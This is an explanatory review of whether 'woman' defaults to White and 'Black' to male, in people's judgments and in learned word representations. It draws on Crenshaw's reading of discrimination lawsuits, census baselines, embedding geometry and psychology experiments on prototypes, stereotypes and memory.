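# Is "Woman" Read as White and "Black" as Male? Default Subgroups in Learned Representations

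## What it means for a category to have a default

A default subgroup is the part of a category that people or computer models assume when someone names the category without further detail. For example, many English speakers picture a woman when they hear "nurse", although the word applies equally to men. Black feminist scholars in the United States argued that talk about women is tacitly about White women, and that talk about Black people is tacitly about Black men. If they are right, Black women are left out of both.

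The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made an influential version of this argument in 1989, about discrimination law. Lepori (2020), in *Unequal Representations*, used it to predict that software that learns word meanings from text would represent the supposedly race-neutral category "woman" as implicitly White and the supposedly gender-neutral category "Black" as implicitly male. Either claim could be true without the other, and they need different evidence, mostly because the United States has far more White women than Black women but roughly as many Black women as Black men.

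### Marked groups and prototypes

Linguists call a form marked when it carries an extra sign and unmarked when it doesn't. For example, "visit" is unmarked, and the ending in "visited" marks the past tense. The linguist Deborah Tannen describes the unmarked meaning as "what you think of when you're not thinking anything special". In her account, endings such as "-ess" and "-ette" mark a word as female, and most unmarked forms convey "male".

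A group of people can also be marked, when writers name its race or gender, or unmarked, when they leave it unsaid. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), a study of how language models describe people from different groups, cites an observation from earlier linguistics that US writers usually mention White people without mentioning race, but often label everyone else. Men are likewise unmarked for gender. So "woman" specifies gender but not race, "Black" specifies race but not gender, and "Black woman" specifies both. The two-part claim is that readers assume the unmarked value when one is missing, and so read "woman" as White and "Black" as male.

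Cheng and colleagues use "unmarked" both for groups that writers mention without a label and for groups that readers assume. It is safer to keep these two senses separate because they require different tests. Counting how often writers put "White" in front of "woman" doesn't show what readers assume when the word is missing. The method in *Marked Personas* cannot test this assumption, since the researcher has to name the unmarked group before starting. The study sets White and man as the defaults based on earlier work on web data, then looks for the words that distinguish other groups from them.

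A prototype is the example of a category that people treat as most typical. Most people find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Typicality does not depend only on numbers, since chickens vastly outnumber robins but seem less typical. Psychologists have applied this idea to social groups in the intersectional invisibility hypothesis, which holds that people in two subordinate groups get overlooked because they fit the prototype of neither. Black women would then be seen as less typical women than White women, and less typical Black people than Black men.

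### Words as lists of numbers

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns these lists from co-occurrence, meaning which words appear near each other in a large body of text, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, or vector, in space. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions (the static ones that Lepori tested have 300), but the geometry works the same way in two dimensions.

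Static embeddings, such as the widely used GloVe, give a word the same vector in every sentence. If the software also ignores capital letters, "black" in "black coffee" and "Black" in "Black voters" share a vector. Contextualized embeddings, such as those from the language model BERT, give a word a new vector each time it occurs, based on the words around it.

English has no single word for "Black woman", so studies of static embeddings often use first names common in a group as stand-ins. With BERT, researchers can put the phrase itself into a template, a fixed sentence with a slot for a group label, such as "The [label] is here".

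The usual measure of how closely two vectors u and v point the same way is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on length, so doubling every number in a vector doesn't change its cosine with any other vector.

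Suppose that "woman" has the vector (4, 3), that a name common among White women has (3, 4), and that a name common among Black women has (0, 5). Each vector has length 5. The cosine between "woman" and the White woman's name is (4×3 + 3×4) / 25 = 0.96. For the Black woman's name, it is (4×0 + 3×5) / 25 = 0.60. "Woman" is closer to the White woman's name, which seems to support the claim that "woman" is read as White.

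If "man" is at (4, −3), its cosine is 0 with the White woman's name and −0.60 with the Black woman's name. The cosine with "woman" is therefore higher than the cosine with "man" by 0.96 for the White woman's name and by 1.20 for the Black woman's name, so the Black woman's name is the more female of the two on this comparison. These numbers are invented, but real studies also involve a choice between raw closeness and closeness relative to another word, and that choice can change the answer. Some studies don't use the cosine at all. Lepori, for example, uses a measure based on rank correlation.

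### Four readings of the claim

People who say that "woman" is implicitly White may have any of four things in mind, and each has a counterpart for "Black".

| Reading | "Woman" as White | "Black" as male |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions | Most women mentioned in text are White | Most Black people mentioned in text are men |
| Typicality | People treat White women as the most typical women | People treat Black men as the most typical Black people |
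| Vectors | The vector for "woman" lies nearer to White women's names or labels than to Black women's | The vector for "Black" lies nearer to Black men's names or labels than to Black women's |
| Output | A model asked for "a woman" produces a White one | A model asked for "a Black person" produces a man |

One of these four can be true without the others, but studies that support one are often cited as evidence for another.

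*The Development of Intersectional Social Prototypes* reports experiments on typicality in which 249 children and adults sorted photographs of faces as women or men as fast as they could. In the first study, participants took longer to sort Black women as women than to sort White or Asian women as women. This is evidence about how people categorize faces and has no direct bearing on whom newspapers write about. It also differs slightly from the claim that the typical woman is White, because participants sorted Asian women faster than Black women too.

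The women a text mentions and the word vectors learned from it can suggest opposite defaults. For example, a newspaper might write only about White women and never state their race. The word "White" would never appear near "woman", so a program trained on the newspaper would have no basis in the text for placing the two words close together. If the paper then ran one story about a "Black woman", "Black" would be the only race word that appeared near "woman". The vector for "woman" could still be close to White women's first names, since the paper would be full of them. A researcher who tests race labels and one who tests names might then report opposite results from the same embeddings.

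A model's output depends on how it selects among options as well as on its word vectors. Suppose training leaves a model with a 75% probability of White for "a woman". If it always picks the most likely option, it will produce a White woman every time. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, it will do so three times in four. Developers can also train a model to vary the people it describes or draws, which changes the output regardless of its word vectors.

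A language model can finish a story about a woman without mentioning her race, and counting that omission as "White" assumes the default being tested. An image generator has less room to leave race unspecified, since a realistic picture of a face has to show some skin colour.

A finding about people's defaults is at best a hint about a language model's, and vice versa. A model learns from what people wrote, which leaves out much of what they assume and includes many things that today's readers would not assume.

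### What to expect with no default at work

A category has a default when one subgroup's share exceeds a baseline, the share one would expect if nobody assumed anything. The obvious baseline is the subgroup's share of the population. In the Census Bureau's *United States* table of estimates for July 2025, people whose only race is White make up 72.3% of the population, or 56.1% without those who are also Hispanic or Latino. A study that treats "Latina" as a separate group from "White" should therefore use a lower baseline than one that does not. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 105.2 million White women among 140.2 million women aged 16 and over in 2025, or 75%. That count includes White Hispanic women and leaves out people in institutions and the armed forces. Black women are about 14% of the same total.

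So if "woman" mostly evokes White women, that is not by itself evidence of a default. If 100 Americans each picture an American woman and 75 of them picture a White woman, the share matches the population. Even if all 100 do, the excess is only 25 points, and with a sample of 100, chance alone typically moves the figure by about four points in either direction.

Among Black people in the United States, by contrast, women and girls are a slight majority. *The Economic State of Black Women in the United States* (Dumas, 2026) puts their number at about 21 million, or 51%. Among those aged 16 and over, women's share is 53.7% in Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, partly because these exclude prisoners and serving soldiers, most of whom are men. On either figure, a reader with no default would picture a Black man slightly less than half the time, so population shares cannot explain a clear male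 majority.

A reader who always assumes the most likely case would take every American woman of unstated race to be White, simply from knowing the population. The same reader would take every "Black American" of unstated gender to be a woman, because Black women outnumber Black men in the United States. Population shares may therefore be enough to explain why "woman" is read as White, but a male reading of "Black" needs some other explanation.

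The male half of the claim is still not easy to establish, because models learn from the people whom texts mention, and those people are not a random sample of the population. Suppose that 70% of the Black people in a body of text are men, because so much of it concerns politicians and athletes. A model that treats "a Black person" as male seven times in ten is then reproducing the text it learned from. If 70% of the White people in the same text are also men, the male reading applies to people in general and is not specific to "Black". This is plausible because men are the unmarked case in English, so a good test compares "Black" with "White" or with plain "person". The White half of the claim needs a similar comparison between "woman" and "man". On the Bureau's figures, 77% of US men aged 16 and over are White, and if "man" reads as White just as strongly as "woman" does, the default is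 not specific to women.

Vectors are even harder to judge, because a cosine has no natural baseline. We can use the census to work out what share of women in a representative sample should be White, but not how much closer "woman" should be to White women's names than to Black women's. Even text that mentioned each group of American women in proportion to its numbers could well produce some gap, so a gap for "woman" is weaker evidence of a default than it looks. If "Black" is closer to men's names than to women's, that is harder to explain by population numbers, provided that "Black" is also compared with "White" or "person".

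The right baseline also depends on when the text was written. Pew Research Center's *Race and Hispanic origin population* (2026) shows that the non-Hispanic White share of the US population fell from 83.5% in 1970 to 69.1% in 2000 and 56.3% in 2024. A model trained on old US newspapers therefore learned from text written when the White share was higher than it is now.

These figures are all American. Most women in Nigeria are Black and most women in Japan are Asian, so a Nigerian or Japanese reader who took "woman" to mean a White woman would depart much further from the local population than an American would. Cheng and colleagues also note that the meaning and status of social categories depend on context, and that other settings may have other defaults. English text on the web comes from writers in many countries, so the US census is a better baseline for American respondents than for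 a model trained on that text.

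## The argument from discourse about race and sex discrimination

The two-part claim predates language models. In 1982, Gloria T. Hull, Patricia Bell-Scott and Barbara Smith edited *All the Women Are White, All the Blacks Are Men*, an anthology of Black women's studies whose full title goes on to add "But Some of Us Are Brave". Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, started from that title and asked why judges, feminists and civil rights leaders so often talked as if it were true.

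Crenshaw's explanation is the single-axis framework, her term for the habit of treating discrimination as a matter of race or of sex but never of both at once. People who think this way study racism through victims who have no other disadvantage, usually middle-class Black men, and sexism through middle-class White women. Crenshaw calls these the "otherwise-privileged" members of each group. Their experiences come to define what racism and sexism are, so a Black woman whose experience matches neither has trouble showing that anyone discriminated against her.

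She compares the result to a crowded basement where people stand on one another's shoulders, with the most disadvantaged at the bottom. The people upstairs open a hatch but admit only those who can say they would already be upstairs "but for" one obstacle. A White woman can say that her employer would have promoted her but for her sex, while a Black woman often cannot say this about her sex alone or her race alone.

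This argument is about who counts as the standard victim of discrimination. It is narrower than the claim that people picture a White woman when they hear "woman", and it also involves class, which the two-part claim leaves out.

### Three lawsuits

Crenshaw's main evidence is three lawsuits that Black women brought under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans discrimination by employers.

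In the first case, five Black women sued General Motors over layoffs at its St. Louis plant. GM laid off its newest workers first, and the women argued that this prolonged the effects of its earlier refusal to hire Black women. According to the federal appeals court's decision, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (8th Cir. 1977), the plant employed one Black woman before 1970, a janitor. Some women worked in the "cushion room", making seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. GM hired 154 Black women from 1970 to 1973. In January 1974 it cut about a quarter of its workforce, including every Black woman in production.

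The trial court had ruled against the women in 1976, holding that they could sue over race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It reasoned that GM had hired women before the Civil Rights Act took effect, so the seniority system could not be prolonging past discrimination against women. Crenshaw points out that those women were White. The court thought that the plaintiffs might have a case on race but wanted them to join another lawsuit against GM. They objected that their claim concerned Black women specifically.

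So the hiring of White women settled whether GM had discriminated against women. Crenshaw concludes that the court defined sex discrimination by White women's experiences and race discrimination by Black men's. The ruling supports her claim about sex better than her claim about race. The court never said that GM treated Black people fairly because it hired Black men. It came closest to using Black men as the standard when it worried about giving Black women "greater standing than, for example, a black male".

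Even on the sex discrimination claim, the judge need not have had White women in mind. If "women" means all women, then hiring any women shows that GM had no rule against hiring women. This is bad reasoning about discrimination, because an employer could then exclude one group of women as long as it hired another, but it doesn't require any idea of what a typical woman is like.

The Eighth Circuit wrote that it did not "subscribe entirely" to the trial court's reasoning. It upheld part of the outcome on other grounds, after two new Supreme Court decisions, and reversed the rest. Crenshaw discusses only the trial court's ruling.

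In the second case, a Black woman named Tommie Moore sued Hughes Helicopters over promotions to supervisor and to the six highest grades of skilled work. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, Inc., a Div. of Summa Corp* (1983), those grades had 435 workers in June 1979. Eight were women, and none of them was Black. These figures could have supported a case on behalf of all women, but the courts would not let Moore bring one. She had complained to the federal employment commission of discrimination against her only as a Black woman, and the judges doubted that she could adequately represent White women.

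Crenshaw objects that leaving race out of a claim does not make it more inclusive. A White woman who says that her employer discriminates "against females" has no reason to mention race, because her race did not harm her. Her complaint therefore sounds as if it covers all women, while Moore's sounds like a special case. Linguists would call "female" unmarked for race and "Black female" marked. On Crenshaw's reading, the court took the unmarked term to describe White women's claims.

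That is a plausible reading, but the court never had to decide whether a White woman could represent Black women. The Ninth Circuit also relied on the trial judge's conclusion, which Crenshaw does not discuss, that Moore did not believe Hughes discriminated against Black men in choosing supervisors. The judge based this conclusion on Moore's deposition, and it was one reason for not letting her represent Black men.

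Moore then had to prove her case with figures on Black women alone, and she lost. Much depended on the baseline used to predict how many Black women would be in the top grades. Black women made up nearly 6% of the workers in her bargaining unit in June 1979, which would predict about 26. The court wanted a comparison with qualified workers instead. Crenshaw reports that the court cited a figure of 0.2% for comparable jobs in the Los Angeles area, which would predict fewer than one.

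Black women won the third case, but the court left out Black men. Willie Mae Payne sued Travenol Laboratories in 1972, along with another Black woman and a Black man, over race discrimination at its pharmaceutical plant in Cleveland, Mississippi. The trial court at first let the three represent all Black workers and applicants. The plaintiffs later added a claim of sex discrimination, because Travenol typically gave men the better-paid job of moving materials and women the worse-paid job of filling and inspecting bottles. The man withdrew for religious reasons, and the court removed Black men from the case. It then found discrimination by both race and sex, but its remedies covered only Black women.

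Crenshaw sees the same logic here as in Moore's case, with the court judging Black women unfit to represent Black people as a whole. The Fifth Circuit gave a more ordinary explanation in *Payne v. Travenol Laboratories, Inc* (1982). The women argued that Travenol favored men at their expense, so their interests conflicted with those of Black men on that point. The judges added that courts should not "lightly reject" a Black woman's claim to represent all Black people and all women, and should first look for an actual conflict.

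When the plaintiffs complained only about race, the trial court let two women and one man represent all the Black workers. This fits the idea that courts treated race and sex separately, but it is weak evidence that they thought of Black people as men.

The three cases seem to conflict. The trial court in the GM case refused to see that Black women's experience could differ from White women's, while the other courts thought Black women too different to represent anyone else. Crenshaw replies with the analogy that gave intersectionality its name. She compares discrimination to traffic at an intersection, where an accident can involve cars from one direction or from several at once. Black women sometimes face the discrimination White women face, sometimes what Black men face, sometimes both together, and sometimes discrimination that only Black women face.

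I find this reply convincing about discrimination, but it makes the cases weaker evidence about defaults, since the theory is consistent with a court treating Black women either as the same or as different.

Court rulings that accepted Black women's combined claims of race and sex discrimination would count against the argument, and some courts did accept them. Crenshaw cites a 1980 appeals decision, *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association*, which held that Title VII protects Black women. She replies that even these courts treated such claims as raising unusual issues. Three chosen cases cannot show how common either approach was.

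Crenshaw's best comparison is in a footnote about White men who sue for "reverse discrimination". Their claims also combine race and sex, so by the trial court's logic in the GM case they should lose. They cannot prove race discrimination if the employer treats White women well, or sex discrimination if it treats Black men well. Crenshaw found no case in which a court rejected White men's claims for this reason. The legal problem is the same and only the group differs, so the comparison is good evidence that courts treated White men as the unmarked case. That is related to the two-part claim but is not the same as either half.

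### Feminist and antiracist politics

The evidence that "Black" meant Black men is stronger outside the courts. Crenshaw quotes the 19th-century writer Anna Julia Cooper. The Black leader Martin Delany had said that wherever he was allowed to enter, the race entered with him, and Cooper answered that only a Black woman could say that. Nearly a century later, the sociologist William Julius Wilson wrote about poor Black families, many of them headed by women, and proposed reforms that began with jobs for Black men. Crenshaw agrees that the men needed jobs but criticizes Wilson for not considering reforms that would support single mothers directly. She also argues that the lynching of Black men dominated Black politics on sexual violence, while the rape of Black women received much less attention.

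Crenshaw's example of "woman" being read as White is a 1977 law review article stating that people learn to see women as dependent and passive. She replies that Americans have not generally seen Black women as passive, and that a common stereotype portrays them as domineering. The article's statement about "women" holds only for White women, so it treats a subgroup as the whole category. Crenshaw concedes that most feminist writing on the subject is less simplistic than the statement she quotes.

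She also describes an exercise in which female law professors each listed the three main factors that described them. Almost all the White women put gender first or second, and none mentioned race. All the women of color put race first and gender second. This is an anecdote about one small group, but it suggests why a text might state a Black woman's race but not a White woman's.

### "Blacks and women"

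Another footnote in Crenshaw's paper concerns the phrase "Blacks and women". Suppose a firm reports that it employs 20 Blacks and 30 women. Anyone who adds these to get 50 assumes that the firm employs no Black women. If it employs ten, the total is 40. The phrase names two separate groups only if Black women are left out of one or both. Crenshaw suggests that a speaker who explicitly included them would say "Blacks and white women" or "Black men and all women".

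Her two alternatives also show the limits of the argument. "Blacks and white women" counts Black women as Black, and "Black men and all women" counts them as women. Excluding Black women from one group is enough to keep the two groups from overlapping, so the original phrase supports at least one half of the two-part claim but doesn't show which. One example that Crenshaw takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Spelman does support the White half. An article on Blacks and women in the military left the race of the "women" unstated, and it became clear that the word excluded Black women only when the article mentioned them.

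Pairing two words can also narrow what they mean. Many people count the thumb as a finger, but in "fingers and thumbs" the word "fingers" excludes thumbs. Likewise, "women" might exclude Black women in "Blacks and women" but include them when used alone. Crenshaw acknowledges that some people who use the phrase mean to include Black women.

In 2012, the public health researcher Lisa Bowleg similarly objected that the phrase "women and minorities" implies that nobody belongs to both groups. The phrase has the same ambiguity, and it is weaker evidence about "Black" in particular because "minorities" covers many other people.

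### A psychological version

In 2008, the psychologists Valerie Purdie-Vaughns and Richard Eibach developed this argument into the intersectional invisibility hypothesis. It starts from androcentrism, the bias that treats men as the standard human beings, and ethnocentrism, the bias that treats the dominant ethnic group (White people in the United States) as the standard. According to the hypothesis, androcentrism makes the prototype of a Black person a man, and ethnocentrism makes the prototype of a woman White. Black women fit neither prototype, so people overlook them. The hypothesis also covers sexuality, with straight people as the standard.

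An older view, often called double jeopardy, holds that the disadvantages of race and sex add up, so Black women should fare worse than Black men and White women. Intersectional invisibility predicts a more mixed outcome. If people who are hostile to Black people mainly have Black men in mind, Black women may escape some of the most direct hostility, but historians, political campaigns and courts are more likely to neglect them. So evidence that Black men are treated more harshly does not refute intersectional invisibility, and may even support it.

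The hypothesis gives each half of the two-part claim its own cause. It also predicts that androcentrism makes the prototype of a White person male and that ethnocentrism makes the prototype of a man White, which discussions of Black women can obscure. So the hypothesis could still be right if "Black" turned out to be no more male than "White". Psychologists have since tested the hypothesis in experiments on people.

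### From discourse to language models

Crenshaw was writing about courts and political movements, and Lepori's prediction was about word embeddings. Getting from one to the other takes four premises:

1. People who discuss discrimination concentrate on the otherwise-privileged members of each group, meaning White women when the subject is sexism and Black men when it is racism.
2. People who write about other subjects do the same.
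3. A category word takes its meaning from the members of the category whom people discuss most.
4. A model that learns from text inherits that meaning.

If all four are true, a model should represent "woman" as White and "Black" as male. The third and fourth depend on how models learn from co-occurrence. The first two are about what people write and can be judged without looking at a model.

Crenshaw supports the first premise with examples and does not count how often writers leave Black women out. The examples are persuasive evidence about some courts and some political debates, but they all date from 1989 or earlier. Her argument has since become well known, and people who accept it have a reason to name Black women explicitly. Writing about discrimination on today's web may therefore leave Black women out less often than the writing she criticized.

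The second premise is the weaker of the two. Court opinions, feminist theory and civil rights writing are a small part of the text on the web, which also includes news, fiction, sports reports, product reviews and forum posts. Even if the first premise were entirely true, the pattern it describes would have little direct effect on a model trained on all of this text. Crenshaw's explanation for the pattern in law also does not easily extend to other kinds of writing. Discrimination law favors plaintiffs with a single disadvantage because they can show that things would have gone differently but for their race or their sex. People writing reviews or forum posts don't have this reason to focus on those with a single disadvantage.

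Intersectional invisibility could fill this gap, because androcentrism and ethnocentrism should affect writing on any subject. But the argument would then rest on psychology, and the court cases would be only one illustration of it.

Some writers and judges have also singled Black women out, stereotyping them unfairly rather than overlooking them. The Moynihan Report, a 1965 Labor Department study, blamed many of the problems of Black Americans on family structure and lamented the rise of the Black "matriarch". Crenshaw finds a similar theme in *The Vanishing Black Family*, a 1986 television special about households headed by women. Sexual stereotypes of Black women are older. Courts in some states told juries that Black women, unlike White women, were not presumed to be chaste.

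Stereotypes of this kind matter most for the claim that "Black" is read as male. Text about single mothers and welfare may associate "Black" with women, while text about lynching or professional football associates it with men. Whether "Black" leans male in a model could therefore depend on the mix of subjects in its training text. The stereotypes could either preserve or weaken the association between "woman" and White. A writer who describes a "Black matriarch" names her race, so readers may still assume that a woman of unstated race is White. But this habit also puts "Black" beside words for women, and a program that learns from neighboring words might place them closer together.

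## Whom people picture when race or gender is left out

Researchers can test whether people read "Black" as male by asking them to imagine a Black person and seeing whether they imagine a man. In *Gendered race prototypes*, Schug, Alt and Klauer (2015) asked participants to imagine Black, White or Asian people. Participants were more likely to imagine a man when they thought of a Black person than a White person, and less likely when they thought of an Asian person.

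The comparison with White people makes this a good test. Phills, Miller and colleagues (2025) review the experiment in *Multi-region investigation of 'man' as default in attitudes* and note that people tended to imagine a man for White people too, so part of the male reading of "Black" applies to people in general. But participants read "Black" as more male than "White", and population shares cannot explain that difference. For East Asian people, they report that White participants were no more likely to imagine a man than a woman.

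Ghavami and Peplau (2013) instead asked participants to list stereotypes of various groups and compared the 15 most frequent for each. Phills and colleagues report that 11 of the 15 for Black men also appeared on the list for Black people, but only five of the 15 for Black women did. Sesko, Fisher and Biernat (2026), in *Capturing experienced invisibility among people with multiple stigmatized identities*, summarize research in which stereotypes of racial groups generally matched stereotypes of the group's men better than those of its women. They also cite work on Asian people that found the reverse.

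### Attitudes in more than 40 regions

Phills and colleagues looked for the same default in attitudes. They surveyed more than 5,000 people, mostly students, through psychology laboratories in over 40 regions. Participants rated, on scales from 0 to 100, how warm, positive and favorable they felt toward Black, White and East Asian people, and how much they liked them. They also rated the women and the men of each group.

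The researchers reasoned that if people have men in mind when they rate "Black people", those ratings should correlate more strongly with their ratings of Black men than with their ratings of Black women. They adjusted each rating for how the participant felt about people, women or men in general, then subtracted the correlation for Black women from the correlation for Black men.

| Group | Difference in correlation (positive means closer to the men) | 99.5% confidence interval |
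|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| East Asian people | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| White people | −0.08 | −0.14 to −0.02 |

Each row leaves out participants who belonged to the group in question. "Black people" leaned toward men and "White people" toward women, so "Black" was again more male than "White". The effect is small. The researchers had decided in advance to disregard any difference whose whole interval fell within 0.1 of zero, and the interval for Black people extends only slightly beyond that range. They also suggest that words such as "warm" may have brought women to mind, which could explain the surprising result for White people. If so, the survey may understate how far "Black people" leans toward men.

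Black women in the survey showed no clear male default, but there were only 180 of them, and the interval for their result (−0.18 to 0.24) is too wide to show that they differ from other respondents.

A mouse-tracking study, *Asian Men and Black Women Hold Weaker Race Gender Associations*, gives better evidence that the default depends on who is answering. Mouse-tracking records the path of the cursor as people choose between answers, and a path that bends toward the answer they didn't choose suggests that they were drawn to it. According to PsyPost's *People associate Black with male and Asian with female* (2022), participants in the United States and China typically linked Black people with men and Asian people with women. White participants made these associations as strongly as the other participants did as a group. Black women and Asian men, whom the associations leave out, held weaker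 ones.

People therefore do tend to read "Black" as male, at least in the United States. The tendency appears in what they imagine, in the traits they list and, weakly, in their attitudes. They lean toward men more for "Black" than for "White", though this doesn't mean they forget that Black women exist.

### Two explanations and the case of Asian women

Intersectional invisibility attributes the male default to androcentrism. But androcentrism should apply to every race, so it does not explain why people associate "Black" with men more strongly than "White", or why they associate "Asian" with men less strongly.

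Gendered race theory does explain this. Johnson, Freeman and Pauker, in *Race is Gendered* (2012), argue that race and sex categories overlap in the stereotypes and facial features people associate with them. For example, Lei, Leshin and colleagues, in *How Race and Gender Shape the Development of Social Prototypes* (2021), note that Americans stereotype both Black people and men as aggressive, and both Asian people and women as passive. On this theory, Black men and Asian women fit both of their categories well, while Black women and Asian men fit neither.

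Both theories predict that people will overlook Black women, so evidence about Black women alone cannot decide between them. They disagree about Asian people:

| Question | Intersectional invisibility | Gendered race theory |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the most typical woman? | A White woman | An Asian woman |
| Who is the most typical man? | A White man | A Black man |
| Is the typical Black person a man or a woman? | A man | A man |
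| Is the typical Asian person a man or a woman? | A man | A woman |
| Is the typical White person a man or a woman? | A man | No strong prediction |

The experiment by Schug and colleagues supports gendered race theory, because participants imagined a man less often for "Asian" than for "White". But in the attitude survey, among 1,305 participants in the United States, attitudes toward East Asian people were 0.10 closer to attitudes toward East Asian men than to attitudes toward East Asian women. Phills and colleagues had predicted otherwise, and they treat the result as exploratory because the sample was smaller than planned. The two findings may conflict because how people feel about a group need not depend on whom they picture.

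Stereotypes of behavior fit gendered race theory better. In *Is what's unexpected undesirable?* (2026), participants rated how much they would expect various behaviors from typical members of each group. They expected stereotypically masculine behavior more from Black people than from Asian people (average ratings of 3.56 and 3.09) and stereotypically feminine behavior less (2.99 and 3.33). They also expected masculine behavior about as much from Black women as from Black men.

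This last result matters for the two-part claim because stereotyping people as masculine is different from picturing them as male. A person could associate Black people with toughness and still picture as many Black women as Black men, thinking of both as tough. *Race-Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language* describes the evidence that people stereotype Black people as masculine as robust, but that evidence does not by itself show that "Black" brings a man to mind.

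### Who counts as a typical woman

The evidence that people read "woman" as White is weaker. Lei and colleagues ran the most direct test, in two studies with 543 children in total. In the first, 178 children aged three to ten at a museum in New York City chose photographs for a book to teach a cartoon alien about men, women and people. For "women", they saw photographs of one Black, one White and one Asian woman, whom the researchers had matched for apparent age and attractiveness.

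If the children had chosen at random, they would have picked each woman a third of the time. They did not reliably favor a woman of any one race, and neither their own race nor their age made a clear difference. But for "men" they favored the White man, and this preference grew with age. Across both studies combined, children most often chose a White girl to represent girls but an Asian woman to represent women.

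Neither theory explains all of the children's choices. Intersectional invisibility correctly predicts the choices for men and girls, and gendered race theory correctly predicts the choice for women. The comparison between "man" and "woman" matters more for the two-part claim, and these children linked Whiteness more clearly with men than with women.

Children in New York are a poor guide to what American adults think, and some evidence suggests that adults see White women as more typical of women than Black women are. The University of Michigan's *Black women often ignored by social justice movements* (2020) describes research in which people were less likely to see a Black woman than a White woman as a "typical woman". Sesko and colleagues report that stereotypes of "women" match those of White women better than those of Asian, Black, Latina or Middle Eastern women. This last finding supports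 intersectional invisibility, since gendered race theory predicts the closest match for Asian women.

But people can see someone as a less typical member of a group and still include them in it, just as they count a penguin as a bird. None of these experiments asked adults to imagine "a woman" and then recorded the race they pictured, the way Schug and colleagues recorded gender.

People seem to share a sense that Black women are less typical women. It is much less clear that they see the typical woman as White, because they sometimes see Asian women as equally or more typical.

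### Faces and voices

Some researchers have measured typicality indirectly, through speed and memory. People usually categorize typical examples faster, so a slower response suggests that an example is less typical. In 2014, Thomas, Dovidio and West timed people as they categorized others by race and by gender. According to *On intersectionality* (Billups, Thelamour and colleagues, 2022), participants took longer to categorize Black women both as Black and as women. This is one of the few experiments to address both halves of the claim with the same method.

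In the face-sorting experiments in *The Development of Intersectional Social Prototypes*, Lei and colleagues report that the children sorted Black, White and Asian men equally quickly and accurately. Gendered race theory predicts that Black men are easy to recognize as men and Asian men hard, and Johnson and colleagues found that pattern. The children showed only the difficulty with Black women.

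Slow sorting may also result from the photographs rather than from what people assume when they hear a word. Johnson and colleagues argue that some facial features vary with both race and sex, so some faces could be harder to classify. *The Development of Intersectional Social Prototypes* used only four photographs for each combination of race and gender, so a few unusual faces could have had a large effect. An experiment that uses only words avoids this problem.

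Memory experiments test whether people notice Black women as individuals. In *Prototypes of race and gender*, Sesko and Biernat (2010) report two studies, one on faces and one on speech. In the second, participants had to remember who said what in a group conversation. White participants made more mistakes about Black women than about White women, Black men or White men. People's frequent difficulty recognizing faces of other races would not alone explain the gap between Black women and Black men, because it would affect both equally.

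Asian people again provide the better test. If belonging to two subordinate groups makes people forgettable, participants should confuse Asian women more often than Asian men. Schug and colleagues instead found more errors about what Asian men had said. Gendered race theory predicts this result, which is hard to reconcile with intersectional invisibility in its original form.

The memory results support the idea that people overlook Black women, but they provide little evidence about defaults. Someone could forget what a Black woman said because she seemed atypical, or because they paid less attention to her for some other reason. Neither would show that the same person takes "woman" to mean "White woman".

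### The lens account

In both intersectional invisibility and gendered race theory, prototypes are fairly stable. Context matters more in the lens account, which the psychologists Christopher Petsko and Galen Bodenhausen proposed in 2020. In this account, people usually see someone through one lens at a time. They may see a Black woman as a woman, as a Black person or specifically as a Black woman, and while they use one lens, their assumptions about the other categories have less effect.

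According to *Stereotyping, prejudice, and discrimination at the intersection of race and gender* (Hudson, Myer and Berney, 2024), the lens an observer uses depends on how easily it comes to mind, how well it fits the situation, and what the observer's goals are. Gender, for example, comes to mind easily because people use it so often, and it fits a conversation about raising children especially well. This account helps to reconcile findings that otherwise look contradictory. In one study, Black women escaped the backlash that others face for assertive behavior, while in another, people punished Black women twice over for failing as leaders.

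The lens account is about how people see someone whose race and gender they know, so it doesn't directly predict whom they picture when one of these is missing. A natural extension is that the default varies with the topic. "A Black parent at the school gate" might bring a woman to mind, and "a Black suspect" a man. If so, an experiment that uses the phrase "a Black person" with no context measures only one of many defaults.

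The sorting experiments are a problem for a strict version of the account. Race slowed participants down even when the task was to sort faces by gender, which made gender the relevant category. This does not refute the account, because under the account other categories can still have some influence, just less. But it shows that people don't put race aside merely because a task concerns gender.

Connor and colleagues (2022) tested the related idea that one category dominates the rest. They used a version of the Implicit Association Test, which times participants as they sort words and people into categories and treats faster responses as a sign of a stronger association. In two experiments with 307 and 533 participants, people associated lower-class targets with negative words more strongly than upper-class ones, and the targets' race made no significant difference. This looks like evidence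 that one category, in this case class, dominates.

Chamberlain, Holroyd and Jenkins (2023), in *Implicit Bias, Intersectionality, Compositionality*, dispute that reading. A test that uses only good and bad words can measure how negative an association is but not its content. It could give poor Black men and poor White men the same score even if people hold quite different negative stereotypes of them. When Connor and colleagues added gender in a later experiment, upper-class women had the most positive associations. But the positive words included "beautiful" and "lovely", which people already associate with women, so the result may reflect the choice of words. Connor and colleagues themselves ultimately favored a mixed account, in which one category often dominates but biases can also compound.

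### What do tests of race or gender measure?

If people do have default subgroups, much of the research on bias may be about narrower groups than the ones it names. Goff and Kahn argued in 2013 that single-axis tests of attitudes to women mostly measure attitudes to White women, and that those of attitudes to Black people mostly measure attitudes to Black men. Chamberlain and colleagues make the same point about concepts. A researcher who thinks they have measured what people associate with "woman" may have measured what they associate with "White woman".

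This may happen because participants supply the missing race or gender themselves, which would be a default in the sense used here, or because researchers supply it. Chamberlain and colleagues note that tests of racial bias typically represent race with words or men's faces. A test that uses only men's faces measures attitudes to Black men regardless of whom participants would have pictured, so Goff and Kahn could be right about such a test even if nobody had a default.

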